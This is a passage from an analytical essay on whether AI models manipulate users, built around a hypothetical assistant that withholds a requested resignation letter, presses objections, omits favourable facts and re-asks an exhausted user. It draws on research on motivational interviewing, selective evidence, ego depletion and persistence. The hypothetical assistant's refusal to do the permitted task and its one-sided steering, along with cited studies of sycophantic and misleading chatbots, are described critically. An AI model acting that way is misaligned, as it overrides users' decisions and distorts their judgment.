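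Prediction doesn't establish causation. A man who defends his drinking for an hour may simply like drinking more than other clients do. Miller and Rose concede this. They doubt that chanting "I will change" a hundred times would do anything, and suggest that commitment talk may be a sign of a decision the client has made privately. If so, the fourth step is doubtful. Maya might defend the bakery to the assistant because she is already sure of it, and defending it might not make her any surer.

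The same drug trial found no overall benefit from adding a motivational interview to treatment. Amrhein looked at the 28% of clients who did badly or misreported their drug use. Their commitment dropped when the therapist presented feedback on their drug use, and again at the end, when the therapist asked them to agree to a plan. Miller's manual required therapists to complete both steps in a single session, whether or not the client was ready. That requirement may explain the poor results, though this is an explanation after the fact. An AI assistant with a rule to mention savings in every conversation about resigning would press on in much the same way.

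### Whether it works better than advice

Miller and Rollnick count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving the method. Overall, the trials suggest a real but modest benefit. Lundahl and Burke, both advocates, put it at 10–15% over comparison treatments, citing a 2010 analysis that Lundahl led.

Results vary a good deal between trials. In three early trials, clients who had a single motivational interview before treatment for alcohol or drug problems were twice as likely to be fully abstinent three to six months later. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior* (2025), a review of research on misinformation, cites a randomised trial in which the method improved blood sugar control in teenagers with diabetes more than supportive visits did. But Miller and Rose also list trials that found no effect on eating disorders, smoking, drug use or drinking, and in some large trials the method worked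 at one site and not at another. In Project MATCH, with 1,726 clients, four sessions did about as well as 12 sessions of either of two other treatments, which makes the method cheaper but not more effective.

The most useful comparison for an assistant is between motivational interviewing and ordinary advice. Gates and colleagues describe a study in which a counsellor telephoned dog owners over three years about brushing their dogs' teeth. One group got motivational interviewing, another got traditional advice, and a third served as a control. Owners who got motivational interviewing brushed more often than the control group and their dogs had less plaque, but on most measures they did no better than the owners who got advice.

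The trial doesn't settle the matter, because one person made all the calls, she was experienced at giving this kind of advice, and it isn't clear that her motivational interviews met the usual standard. But it suggests that plain advice needn't backfire. It gives little reason to worry about an assistant telling Maya about the ten months once, clearly and politely.

### The charge of covert steering

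Motivational interviewing has an ethical problem of its own. The counsellor usually has a choice she wants the client to make. She listens for statements that favour it, repeats them, and asks questions that will draw out more. The client may leave thinking that he reached the conclusion unaided.

Practitioners' own advice supports the charge. Lundahl and Burke recommend that a counsellor reflecting both sides of a smoker's ambivalence end on the health benefits of slowing down, because people tend to pick up on whatever came last. *Why You Get Stuck in Motivational Interviewing* (2026), a blog post from the clinic PsyMontreal, accepts "You're feeling conflicted" as an accurate reply to a client torn between changing and not changing, but recommends saying instead that a part of the client is starting to question whether this can continue. *Motivational Interviewing: moving from why to how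 with autonomy support* (2012) goes further and shows counsellors how to phrase their own suggestions, such as trying nicotine replacement, as reflections of what the client has said.

Some of the benefit may depend on the counsellor steering the conversation in this way. Miller and Rose cite a trial in which problem drinkers cut their heavy drinking more after motivational sessions than after purely non-directive counselling.

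Miller himself wrote about the ethics of the method in 1994, in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention*. He observed that the problem of motivation typically arises when a therapist sees a need for change and the client doesn't. The following year, Withers discussed whether the method is manipulative, describing it as a way to make people notice the conflict between a habit and their longer-term goals. Miller published a reply.

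Miller and Rollnick, who founded the method, later defended it mostly by its purpose. Compassion, one of the four attitudes they require, means putting the client's interests first. They admit that people have used the skills selfishly, and they were dismayed by a book about the method titled *Instant Influence: How to Get Anyone to Do Anything—FAST*. They insist that the method isn't for getting people to do what the practitioner wants. They also say that clients already have their own reasons and motivation, which the counsellor draws out.

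Motivational interviewing is easier to defend by pointing to the client's own concerns than to the counsellor's good purpose. If a smoker really does worry about his lungs, asking about it directs his attention to a good reason, which counts in the counsellor's favour on Klenk's account. A kind motive helps less, because on the hidden-influence account it doesn't make a method any less hidden, and a client can't easily notice that the counsellor repeats his doubts about smoking more often than his enthusiasm for it.

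Gates and colleagues think a vet who wants a different outcome from the client should either follow the client's lead, provided the animal doesn't suffer, or say openly that she and the client want different things. They are especially worried about vets whose pay depends on the revenue they bring in. An assistant that a company provides for its staff would raise the same worry if an employee used it to resign.

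In their guide, Brewer and Bristow also advise practitioners to remain neutral when it isn't clear which change would serve the client, and to end the conversation on a positive note whatever the client decides. Stopping smoking is nearly always good for the smoker, but whether Maya should give up a salary for a bakery depends on how much she values each, so neutrality suits her case.

Staying neutral takes some care because the method's standard questions favor change. Miller and Rollnick give beginners five, including "Why would you want to make this change?" and "What are the three best reasons for you to do it?", and none is about the best reasons against. If Maya were undecided and wanted help thinking, a neutral assistant would ask why she wanted to leave and why she might stay, and give both answers equal attention.

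If the assistant isn't neutral, it treats her better by disagreeing honestly than by asking a leading question. She can easily recognise "I think ten months is too short" as disagreement and reject it. "What worries you most about leaving?" assumes that she is worried, and she has to notice that assumption before she can object to it.

Galley criticises people who keep their arguments to themselves because they distrust the listener's judgment, and he might make a similar criticism of a counsellor who says nothing because the client would only dig in. Miller and Rollnick can reply that the client already knows the arguments. That is true of most smokers and of Maya's ten months, but not of her bonus, which had not come up. The method doesn't support silence about a fact she lacks, because it has the counsellor ask what the person knows in order to fill the gaps.

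### Users who have already decided

Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, says that he intended motivational interviewing to address the specific problem of ambivalence about change, not to serve as a complete psychotherapy. Judging by the conversation, Maya isn't ambivalent. She says, "I've decided. Please write the letter," and expresses no reservations.

Gates and colleagues think it is inaccurate and disrespectful to treat a pet owner's refusal as a motivational barrier when she can't afford a treatment or when her religion forbids euthanasia. In the first case she has made a practical decision within real limits, and in the second she is stating a value. Maya's answer is similar. She has accepted a financial risk for something she wants, and an assistant that kept gently exploring her feelings about it would be refusing to believe her.

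Miller and Rollnick say that for people who see little or no reason to change, becoming ambivalent would be a step forward. That makes sense for a man whose drinking is destroying his liver, and a counsellor may have good reason to ask someone who refuses crisis help what stands in the way. But encouraging ambivalence would be an alarming general policy for an AI assistant, because it would mean trying to create doubts in people who have made up their minds about their own affairs.

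*An approach to persons who are not willing to engage in behavioural change* (2024) tells doctors to ask an unwilling patient's permission before discussing the habit and to make it clear that nobody is pressuring him. Asking again after a clear no would be badgering, however politely the doctor did it.

Sometimes a user who has decided becomes unsure again. If Maya came back a week later and wrote, "The letter's ready but I keep not sending it," she would be describing ambivalence in her own words. The assistant could fairly reflect this back as "You want to go, and something is holding you back." Asking what that is would help her more than another calculation. The assistant should be equally open to a practical answer, such as that she is only waiting for payday.

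Many requests don't call for motivational interviewing. In turn 6, Maya asks where small bakeries buy flour. Replying "You're excited to get started" would be harmless, but it would delay the answer, and a user who got such a reflection with every request would soon find it as tiresome as being argued with.

Chatbots built on motivational interviewing have mostly had an easier task than a general assistant would. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* (2023) describes a program meant to make smokers readier to quit, and *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to write reflections that link a smoker's latest remark to other things about their life. The developers chose the goal in advance, and it was a good one for nearly everyone who would use the program. A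 general assistant has no such goal for Maya, so before using these techniques it would need to know what she wanted to do.

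## Whether giving only one side of the argument manipulates

In turn 4, the assistant sends Maya four risks and leaves out the two cafés that want her bread. Every risk is real, so the assistant hasn't lied, but its selection could leave her with a lower opinion of her bakery than the evidence supports.

### Manipulating with good reasons

Klenk's point that a good argument can be manipulative comes from Moti Gorin. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), Gorin defends it against what he takes to be the dominant view among philosophers, that manipulators always bypass or subvert the other person's ability to reason.

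One of his cases concerns Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. Jacques believes in God, so he carries on. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't lied to him or interfered with his thinking.

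Someone could reply that James exploited a bad reason, since Jacques was wrong to think that he should die if there is no God. So Gorin adds cases in which the reasons are good:

- A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he spends the time giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably say that he had been manipulating her.
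- A presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which won't win her the election. She adopts whichever other policies are most popular and argues for them persuasively. Even if those policies are the right ones, Gorin thinks she has acted manipulatively.

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators treat reasons as tools for influencing people, and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin accepts the first point but not the conclusion, because good reasons sometimes work better than bad ones.

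In a working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin proposes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. A manipulator may want someone to do something he knows she has no good reason to do. He may think she has good reason to do it but not be influencing her because of that reason, like the man planning his lie. Or he may sincerely want what is best for her and still choose his method only because it will work. By contrast, someone persuading rationally will usually stop if he notices halfway through that his argument is unsound, even if the listener is accepting it.

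An assistant that exaggerates risks to protect Maya would belong to the well-meaning kind. As with Klenk's account, we could check by rerunning the conversation with different facts. Suppose she had mentioned that the chain was closing its branches in her city. If the assistant replaced the chain with another risk and never mentioned the good news, it would be choosing facts by whether they discouraged her.

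Gorin needs only the claim that the same sound argument can be manipulative from one speaker and innocent from another. A critic might say that the liar and the candidate are at fault for their hidden plans, not their arguments. This is partly right, since a friend with no such plan could give the same advice innocently, but it is consistent with Gorin's claim. The difficulty for Maya is that she sees only the argument, and she can't tell from that whether it is manipulative.

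Another case in the draft is closer to turn 4. A medical researcher is recruiting terminally ill patients for a drug trial. He tells them truthfully that the new drug often has serious side effects and that in an earlier study it extended life twice as long as the standard drug. He leaves out that this means two months instead of one. Many people would prefer one fairly comfortable month to two bad ones, but his patients can't make that comparison.

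### Leaving out true evidence

Breakey (2023) names and defines this kind of selection in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. The article opens with Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. Because she thinks he would be wrong to do that, she keeps the facts to herself.

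Breakey calls this "rational manipulation," and it has five conditions:

1. The persuader wants to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of something true that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

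Breakey thinks this is usually wrong, even if Anna is right about abortion. Bob presumably wants to weigh all the evidence he would consider relevant, so he hasn't consented to her method, and telling him about it would spoil it. She also substitutes her judgment for his, as a paternalist does. The belief she gives him is fragile too, because if he later comes across the missing facts, he may doubt both her conclusion and her honesty.

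Anna is a better model for a cautious assistant than James because she is sincere, while he cares only about the money. The assistant might leave out the cafés because it expects Maya to treat two interested customers as proof that the bakery will succeed.

Even so, that omission probably isn't manipulation on Breakey's account. He says that leaving out evidence isn't manipulation if the persuader knows the other person already has it, because that person can bring it up. Maya herself told the assistant about the cafés. The verdict would be different if the assistant had found out that the last bakery on her street had done well until its owner retired, and hadn't told her.

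The excuse may be a little too generous. Maya knows about the cafés, but she doesn't know what the assistant thinks of them. She could easily assume that it considered them and decided they made no difference.

### When the listener knows that the speaker has taken a side

Lawyers leave out facts that hurt their clients, and few people think this manipulates the jury. Breakey's fifth condition allows for such cases. If Bob knows that Anna is arguing for one side, he can discount what she tells him, look elsewhere for the rest, or decline to listen. Breakey cites B. J. Diggs, who pointed out in 1964 that some people have a duty to persuade. Politicians speak for their constituents and salespeople sell products. They mustn't lie, but we expect them to give only their own side. We expect the same of an opponent who is openly trying to win a debate.

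Jurors have more protection from one-sided arguments than customers do during a sales pitch, because an opposing lawyer presents the facts the first one left out. Hearing from both sides also gives jurors reason to suspect that each lawyer is leaving something out.

Maya's decision to open the bakery provides a partial defense of turn 4. She has presumably heard plenty in the bakery's favor already and may lack the case against it. That is a good reason for an assistant to concentrate on risks, but it doesn't justify withholding favorable facts she has never heard. She also can't allow for the assistant's role as a critic unless she knows about it.

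Breakey thinks manipulation is a danger when roles are unclear. A doctor may be trying to persuade a patient to accept a treatment but also have a duty to tell him whatever he would find relevant. Someone whose best friend sells cars may expect frank advice and get a sales pitch. An assistant is in a similar position, because Maya asked for a letter and was never told that it had become her opponent.

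Users may also be inclined to see an assistant as neutral. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared language models' replies in everyday conversations with people's replies on Reddit about the same topics. The models tried to persuade in virtually every conversation, mostly with logic and numbers, while people relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. The researchers suggest that this difference may explain why users see the models as objective and impartial.

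If Maya had asked for the case against her plan, a list of risks would be exactly what she ordered.

### What selection does to the odds

The risks in turn 4 should hardly affect Maya's estimate, because ovens break and flour gets more expensive for bakeries that thrive as well as for those that fail. To see how selecting facts can affect her estimate, we need facts that distinguish thriving bakeries from failing ones, so the following example replaces the list with invented facts that do.

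Suppose a bakery like Maya's has an even chance of surviving, and six questions bear on her case. Three have bad answers: a chain has leased the corner shop, her oven is old, and nobody can cover for her if she falls ill. Three have good answers: two cafés want her bread, her rent is fixed, and her market stall sells out every week. Each bad answer is true of two thirds of the bakeries that fail and one third of those that survive. For each good answer, the proportions are reversed. Assume the answers are independent of one another within each of those two groups.

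The odds of success then start at 1 to 1. Each good answer doubles them and each bad answer halves them. With all six answers, these effects cancel out, and the chance of success is still 50%. With only the three bad answers, the odds are 1 to 8, which is 1 chance in 9, or about 11%. If Maya remembers the cafés herself, the odds rise to 1 to 4, or 20%.

Maya's arithmetic in reaching 11% would be correct, but she would be wrongly assuming that the assistant picked its facts regardless of which side they supported. A speaker who chose three of the six at random would pick all three bad ones only one time in 20.

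What she should conclude depends on how she thinks the assistant made its selection:

| What Maya takes the assistant to be doing | Chance of success after she hears the three bad answers |
|---|---|
| Picking three of the six answers at random | 11% |
| Giving three bad answers whenever there are at least three | 26% |
| Giving every bad answer there is | 50% |

In the middle case, the list is still bad news, but weaker. About 90% of failing bakeries would have at least three bad answers out of six, compared with 32% of surviving ones. In the last case, she can tell that the other three questions have good answers because the assistant didn't mention them, so she loses no information.

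A brief disclosure, such as "I've listed only the risks," can therefore correct much of the error. But it works fully only if Maya knows how many questions the assistant looked at, and in practice she won't. She would learn from the disclosure that something was missing, but not that the rent was fixed.

### Experiments on selected evidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested the assumption of impartiality on people. It asked 557 participants to work out a rule from a chatbot's examples, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each example, participants gave their best guess and rated their confidence in it.

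Among participants who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the chatbot used a fixed list of random even numbers. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1's default behavior, and 8.4% found it when Batista and Griffiths told the model to choose true examples that fitted the participant's guess. Their explanation is that someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 treats those numbers as fresh support, although the chatbot picked them to match the guess.

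The bias in this experiment was mostly towards agreeing with people, whereas Maya's assistant disagrees. But for one group, the chatbot chose examples that contradicted each person's guess, and 14.1% of that group found the rule. That is a higher rate than with the default chatbot, but about half the rate with random examples. So an assistant that always contradicts its user isn't necessarily a good substitute for an impartial one.

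Orchinik and Rand (2026) studied disclosure in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a model tried to change people's political views over at least three exchanges. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on one of 15 topics. Some participants first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasize one side of an issue.

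People who saw no warning moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale toward the side the model argued for. A warning reduced this movement by 48%. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would take, but this made no significant further difference, perhaps because they could soon see that for themselves.

So a warning removed about half of the effect. The paper has not yet been through peer review, and political opinions differ from estimates of how a business will do. A warning that halved the influence of the assistant's list of risks might also halve the influence of the assistant's accurate reminder about Maya's bonus. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether warnings make people discount good advice, and they call for research on how to preserve the benefits of accurate AI.

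It is less clear how often models mislead people with selected truths when they could lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models tried to persuade people to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The models made technically true but misleading statements in 37% of their conversations and false ones in 51%. In one analysis, misleading statements were associated with higher odds of success (an odds ratio of 1.58), but in another, only flattery was. Checking an assistant's facts would catch only the false statements.

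### One fresh objection after another

A single list of objections is easy to recognize as one-sided, but the one-sidedness is harder to see if the assistant raises them one at a time, each in answer to something Maya has just said.

Suppose the assistant meets each of her replies with a new fact that halves the odds. If she takes each fact as an impartial report, her estimate falls from 50% to 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and after six objections it is below 2%. Being a little suspicious only slows the fall. If she counts every two objections as one, six still bring her to 11%. To stop the fall, she would have to notice the pattern and discount the later objections more heavily than the early ones.

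The problem gets worse if the assistant never concedes anything. Suppose it mentions the old oven, and Maya replies that the maker will lend her another within a day if it breaks. Her answer should put the odds back to about where they were before the oven came up. The assistant could agree, and they could both drop the subject. If it moves straight on to illness instead, she can't tell whether her answer was any good. By the end of the evening, she could have met four of its six objections without the assistant acknowledging any of her answers.

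Each message could be acceptable by itself, because the fact in it is true, relevant and new, and nobody can fit everything into one reply. Breakey accepts shortage of time as an excuse for leaving things out, but he thinks the excuse no longer holds in long or repeated exchanges. By the fourth objection, the assistant has had plenty of opportunity to mention the fixed rent.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how a chatbot's choice of which evidence to report affects a user over a long conversation. The simulated user reasons perfectly and starts undecided between a true belief and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. They ran 10,000 conversations for each setting.

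One version of the chatbot was limited to true evidence, but sometimes chose whichever piece best supported the user's latest opinion. Even when it did this in only one round out of ten, it led more users to become 99% sure of the false belief than an impartial chatbot did. Users who knew that the chatbot might be biased were misled less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Selected truths misled these informed users more often than invented evidence did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection is harder to detect.

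No people took part, and the simulated chatbot flattered users rather than arguing for a fixed conclusion. An assistant that always objects argues in the same direction every time. In the simulation, 40% of the evidence is unfavorable to the true belief. If the assistant looked at two pieces of evidence each round and reported an unfavorable one whenever it could, it would report one 64% of the time. An impartial speaker would report unfavorable evidence only 60% of the time even if the belief were false. A user who trusted the assistant to be impartial would therefore become confident that a true belief was false, without hearing anything untrue.

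### Whether one short objection needs the other side

None of this means the assistant had to balance its message in turn 1, when it told Maya that her savings would cover ten months. A neighbor who points out a flat tire doesn't also have to praise the engine. Maya can see that the message makes a single point, and she is unlikely to mistake it for a balanced summary of what matters about the bakery. Breakey's account also permits the message, because he allows persuaders to put the points they find most telling first and doesn't expect them to search their memory for contrary evidence. Adding three advantages would have made her read four sentences when she had asked for a letter.

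A short objection needs more care if it gives an overall judgment. "This plan is too risky" implies that the assistant has weighed both sides, so it should do that before saying it, and should be able to tell the user what it counted in the plan's favor.

The assistant also needs more care when a fact it leaves out changes the meaning of one it gives. The researcher's short claim, "twice as long," misled people because he left out the number of months. Suppose the assistant could see in Maya's contract that her employer would pay her $12,000 for unused vacation when she left. Her savings would still cover ten months, but with the vacation pay she would have enough money for twelve. The assistant should mention the vacation pay in the same sentence as the ten months.

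## What repetition and tiredness do to a person's agreement

The list of risks in turn 4 could mislead Maya by leaving things out. In turn 5, when she is exhausted, the assistant asks only "Are you sure?", which gives her no information. If she had answered, "Fine, forget the letter," she would have given in without learning anything new about the bakery or her savings.

Most people think they have seen repetition and tiredness wear someone down into agreeing, and many have done it themselves. The research on these effects is messier than that experience suggests.

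### Cholbi on worn-down self-control

*The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (Cholbi, 2014) starts from the theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced in 1998. According to this theory, self-control is a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Cholbi thinks manipulators can exploit this without lying to people or even talking to them, by arranging for them to face the demanding choices first and the tempting one last.

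Brooks (2017), in *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, describes Cholbi's example of a supermarket shopper who has decided to avoid chocolate and cigarettes. After an hour of comparing prices, recipes and nutrition labels, the shopper sees both products on display at the checkout, tells himself that he needs some sugar, and buys them. Cholbi thinks depletion produces desires that stop the shopper from recognizing and acting on his own considered judgment. The shopper has a reason of sorts, but he wouldn't think it was good enough if asked when he was fresh. He may be worse off than the akratic person in Noggle's account, who still knows what would be best.

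Brooks accepts that depletion may happen but rejects Cholbi's conclusion that a depleted person's character plays no part in what he does. Someone who doesn't crave chocolate will walk past it however tired he is, and someone who usually gives in to cravings acts in character when he eats it.

Brooks also points out that the argument doesn't explain why a person whose self-control has run low would act against his own judgment in particular, since he should find it hard to do anything deliberate. In the shopper's case, the craving explains it. Maya has no craving for her office job, but at midnight she wants the conversation to be over, and while the assistant holds back the letter, the easiest way to end it is to give up. If the letter were already on her screen, she could end the conversation just as easily and keep the letter.

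*Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017), an article about marketing, argues that exploiting depleted willpower is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink. The comparison fits best when the persuader causes the tiredness. An assistant that meets Maya at the end of a long day is more like someone who asks a friend for a loan when he is already drunk. But the assistant is partly responsible for how late it is, because she could have gone to bed after turn 1 if it had written the letter.

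### Whether self-control runs down

Cholbi wrote when ego depletion looked like a solid finding. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their analysis of the published experiments had found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen rested person would outperform a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But another team found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

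Two large replications followed. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* reports a joint experiment by 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which found an effect of 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Defenders of the theory objected that the tasks were not typical of depletion research.

One of those defenders, Kathleen Vohs, then led a replication using tasks that specialists had chosen as typical. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. In one version, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, under easy or difficult rules, and then worked on unsolvable puzzles. In the other, they wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then answered questions that required careful estimation. The effect was 0.06 standard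 deviations and not statistically significant. With an effect that size, a rested person would do better than a tired one about 52% of the time.

That analysis left out 30% of the participants, mostly for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, statistically significant but still tiny. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study doesn't settle whether ego depletion exists. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, says researchers have now established that the effect replicates, and recommends longer and more tiring tasks.

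*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a successful test of that kind, with 2,078 people in 14 samples. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a task that required them to keep looking away from something that attracts the eye. They then did a second task, in which they had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. Tired people did worse than rested people by 0.31 to 0.35 standard deviations, with almost no variation between samples. At that size, a rested person would do better than a tired one about 59% of the time.

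The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a critic of the original theory who has worked with Dang, finds this result convincing. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that Dang's team has rediscovered ordinary tiredness, which appears after long effort and makes people less willing to try, not unable to. He thinks the result doesn't support the vast majority of the 1,000 or more earlier studies, which used brief tasks, and that researchers need to retest each of their claims. One claim that could use retesting is in *Persuasion by proxy*, which reports that people complied more with requests and advertisements merely through a mental connection with someone else who was exercising self-control.

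### What remains of Cholbi's argument

The moral part of the argument doesn't depend on the theory. If Maya gave up the letter for a reason she would reject when rested, her choice would not reflect her values, whether the cause was depleted willpower or a long day.

The claim that one person can easily drain another's self-control is weaker. Five short messages from an assistant are unlikely to have that effect, but a day at the office followed by an evening of planning might. The assistant is therefore more likely to benefit from existing tiredness than to cause it.

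If, as Inzlicht suggests, tired people can still resist but would prefer not to bother, tiredness alone doesn't show that anything is wrong with their agreement. The large studies also used puzzles and reaction tasks, which are very different from telling someone no for the fifth time.

### Asking again after a refusal

In a 2016 experiment on sleep deprivation and false confessions, Steven Frenda and his colleagues had 88 students work on computer tasks and warned them not to press the Escape key because doing so could destroy data. Half of the students later slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, the researchers asked each student to sign a statement that falsely said he or she had pressed the key.

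After one request, 18% of the rested students and 50% of the sleepless ones had signed. The researchers then made a second request to those who had refused, and the totals rose to 39% and 68%. The second request more than doubled the number of rested students who signed.

*How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, a review that draws on this experiment and one other, says sleep-deprived people were five times more likely to sign a false confession. That is close to the odds ratio of 4.5 in Frenda's experiment, but the proportion who signed after one request was less than three times as high as among rested people.

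The experiment shows that tired people agree more readily, and that simply asking a second time can get even rested people to agree. It is less clear why they agreed. Some may have wondered whether they had brushed the key without noticing, and others may have thought it too trivial to argue about. These reasons may not apply to Maya, who knows whether she wants to resign and has more to lose.

Real interrogations can last far longer. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 125 proven false confessions, 84% of which followed interrogations of more than six hours. Because the analysis includes only false confessions, it can't show how many people held out for just as long.

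Heemskerk and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tiring questions from the effect of penalizing a "no." They interviewed students about 20 kinds of misbehavior, under three conditions:

- Some students had to answer 32 tedious follow-up questions each time they denied something. Interviewers also told them that admitting a lot would mean a meeting with a police officer.
- Others answered as many follow-up questions, but their own answers had no effect on how many they got.
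- The rest had no follow-up questions.

Afterwards, the students worked on anagrams that had no solution, and the researchers timed how long they kept trying. Across two experiments, the students who could avoid questions by admitting things lasted 8.5 minutes on average. Those who got the questions whatever they admitted lasted 10.0 minutes, and those who got none lasted 10.9. Only the difference between 8.5 and 10.9 was statistically significant in the full sample. Tedious questions had no clear effect by themselves. In the second experiment, the students who did the anagrams before the interview did not admit significantly more.

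Giving up on an impossible puzzle is weak evidence of poor self-control, since giving up is also sensible. But Heemskerk and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people changed what they admitted to in order to escape immediate questioning, even though this increased their risk of a later penalty. An assistant could create the same incentive by sending another message after every refusal and stopping when the user agrees. The number of messages might then matter less than the fact that only agreement ends them.

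### Hearing a claim more than once

Repetition can also make a claim seem truer. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements they had seen before as truer, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found in 2015 that it can occur even when a statement contradicts what people know. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber later repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised truth ratings the most and further ones added less and less.

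The usual explanation for why repeated statements seem truer is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This can happen without tiredness or pressure, so the person may not notice anything to resist.

Repeating the ten-month figure will probably do little to strengthen Maya's belief in it, because she already accepts it. Repetition has more room to strengthen her belief in a vaguer claim, such as "a chain may open nearby." If the assistant mentioned the chain every evening for a week, she might come to think one was likely to open without hearing any facts about a chain's plans. Seven mentions from one source should count as one piece of evidence.

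The effect is usually modest, and most of the experiments use trivia that participants have little reason to care about. Maya knows her street and her customers, and she can argue back, so the effect on her might be smaller.

### Doctors who persisted with reluctant parents

A 2013 study by Douglas Opel and his colleagues seems to support persistence. They analyzed 111 filmed conversations about childhood vaccines between 16 clinicians and parents of young children, deliberately including many parents who had doubts. About 41% of the parents resisted the clinician's first recommendation. In half of those cases, the clinician pressed on, for example by saying, "He really needs these shots," and 47% of those parents then agreed.

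This seems hard to reconcile with the finding from motivational interviewing that confrontation produces resistance. But the numbers are small. Around 45 parents resisted, clinicians pressed about 23 of them, and about 11 of those changed their minds. The study was also observational, so the clinicians may have pressed mostly when they sensed a parent was wavering.

Wearing parents down seems an unlikely explanation, because a checkup is short. When a clinician holds firm by saying "he really needs these," a parent who suspected the recommendation was routine may learn that the doctor means it. An assistant that repeats a warning gives Maya much weaker evidence, since it might attach the same warning to every resignation letter.

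But some of those parents may have agreed because they wanted to avoid an awkward scene. A 2015 paper by Opel's team, based on the same recordings, gives this some support. When clinicians opened by assuming that the child would have the shots, parents accepted more often but were less likely to rate the visit highly. That result concerns how the conversation began, not what happened after a refusal. People can also dislike a conversation that convinced them, and the recordings don't show how parents felt about their decision afterward.

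### Ten requests and one yes

Persistence could work without persuading or exhausting anyone. Suppose the assistant keeps asking Maya to reconsider, and each time there is a 10% chance that she says yes, regardless of what happened before. The chance that she refuses ten requests in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that she agrees at least once is about 65%.

Nothing about Maya changes during the ten requests, and each time she has a 90% chance of refusing. She ends up agreeing because the assistant keeps asking until she says yes. If it had accepted her first answer, she would have agreed only 10% of the time.

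The assumption that the requests are independent is unrealistic. People differ, so those who refuse the first request are probably harder to persuade than average. A person may also grow more stubborn or more tired as the requests continue. The table shows how the 65% changes under some invented alternatives, each starting with a 10% chance of agreement.

| What happens after the first request | Chance of at least one yes in ten requests |
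|---|---|
| The chance stays at 10% each time | 65% |
| Half of users never agree, and the rest have a 20% chance each time | 45% |
| One user in ten always agrees, and the rest never do | 10% |
| The chance halves after each refusal | 19% |
| The chance rises by two percentage points after each refusal | 88% |

A designer who knows only that 10% of users agree to the first request can't tell which row applies. In Frenda's experiment, 18% of the rested students signed after the first request and, by subtraction, about a quarter of those who refused signed after the second. Among the sleepless students, the rate fell from 50% to about 36%, perhaps because the most compliant had already signed. The second-request figures come from only 36 and 22 people, but they suggest that the chance of a yes doesn't always collapse after a refusal.

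The model also depends on every request being the same. If the seventh request is the first to mention Maya's bonus, and she then agrees to wait three weeks, the bonus is probably the reason.

### The next-morning test

One way to tell whether persuasion or persistence produced someone's agreement is to ask whether she would still agree the next morning, rested and with the same facts. Fleming made a similar point when he imagined the school officials giving Odorizzi a night to think it over, as did Cholbi when he considered what the shopper would say if not depleted.

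Without rest, the test would just be another request. It also needs the same facts, because otherwise a change of mind might mean only that Maya had forgotten a good argument or learned something new from her sister. There is some evidence that tired people are bad at keeping facts straight. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) found in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* that people who had missed a night's sleep were more likely to work misleading information into what they remembered. Maya might wake up believing that the assistant had told her a chain was opening nearby, when it had said only that one might, so the test should let her reread the conversation.

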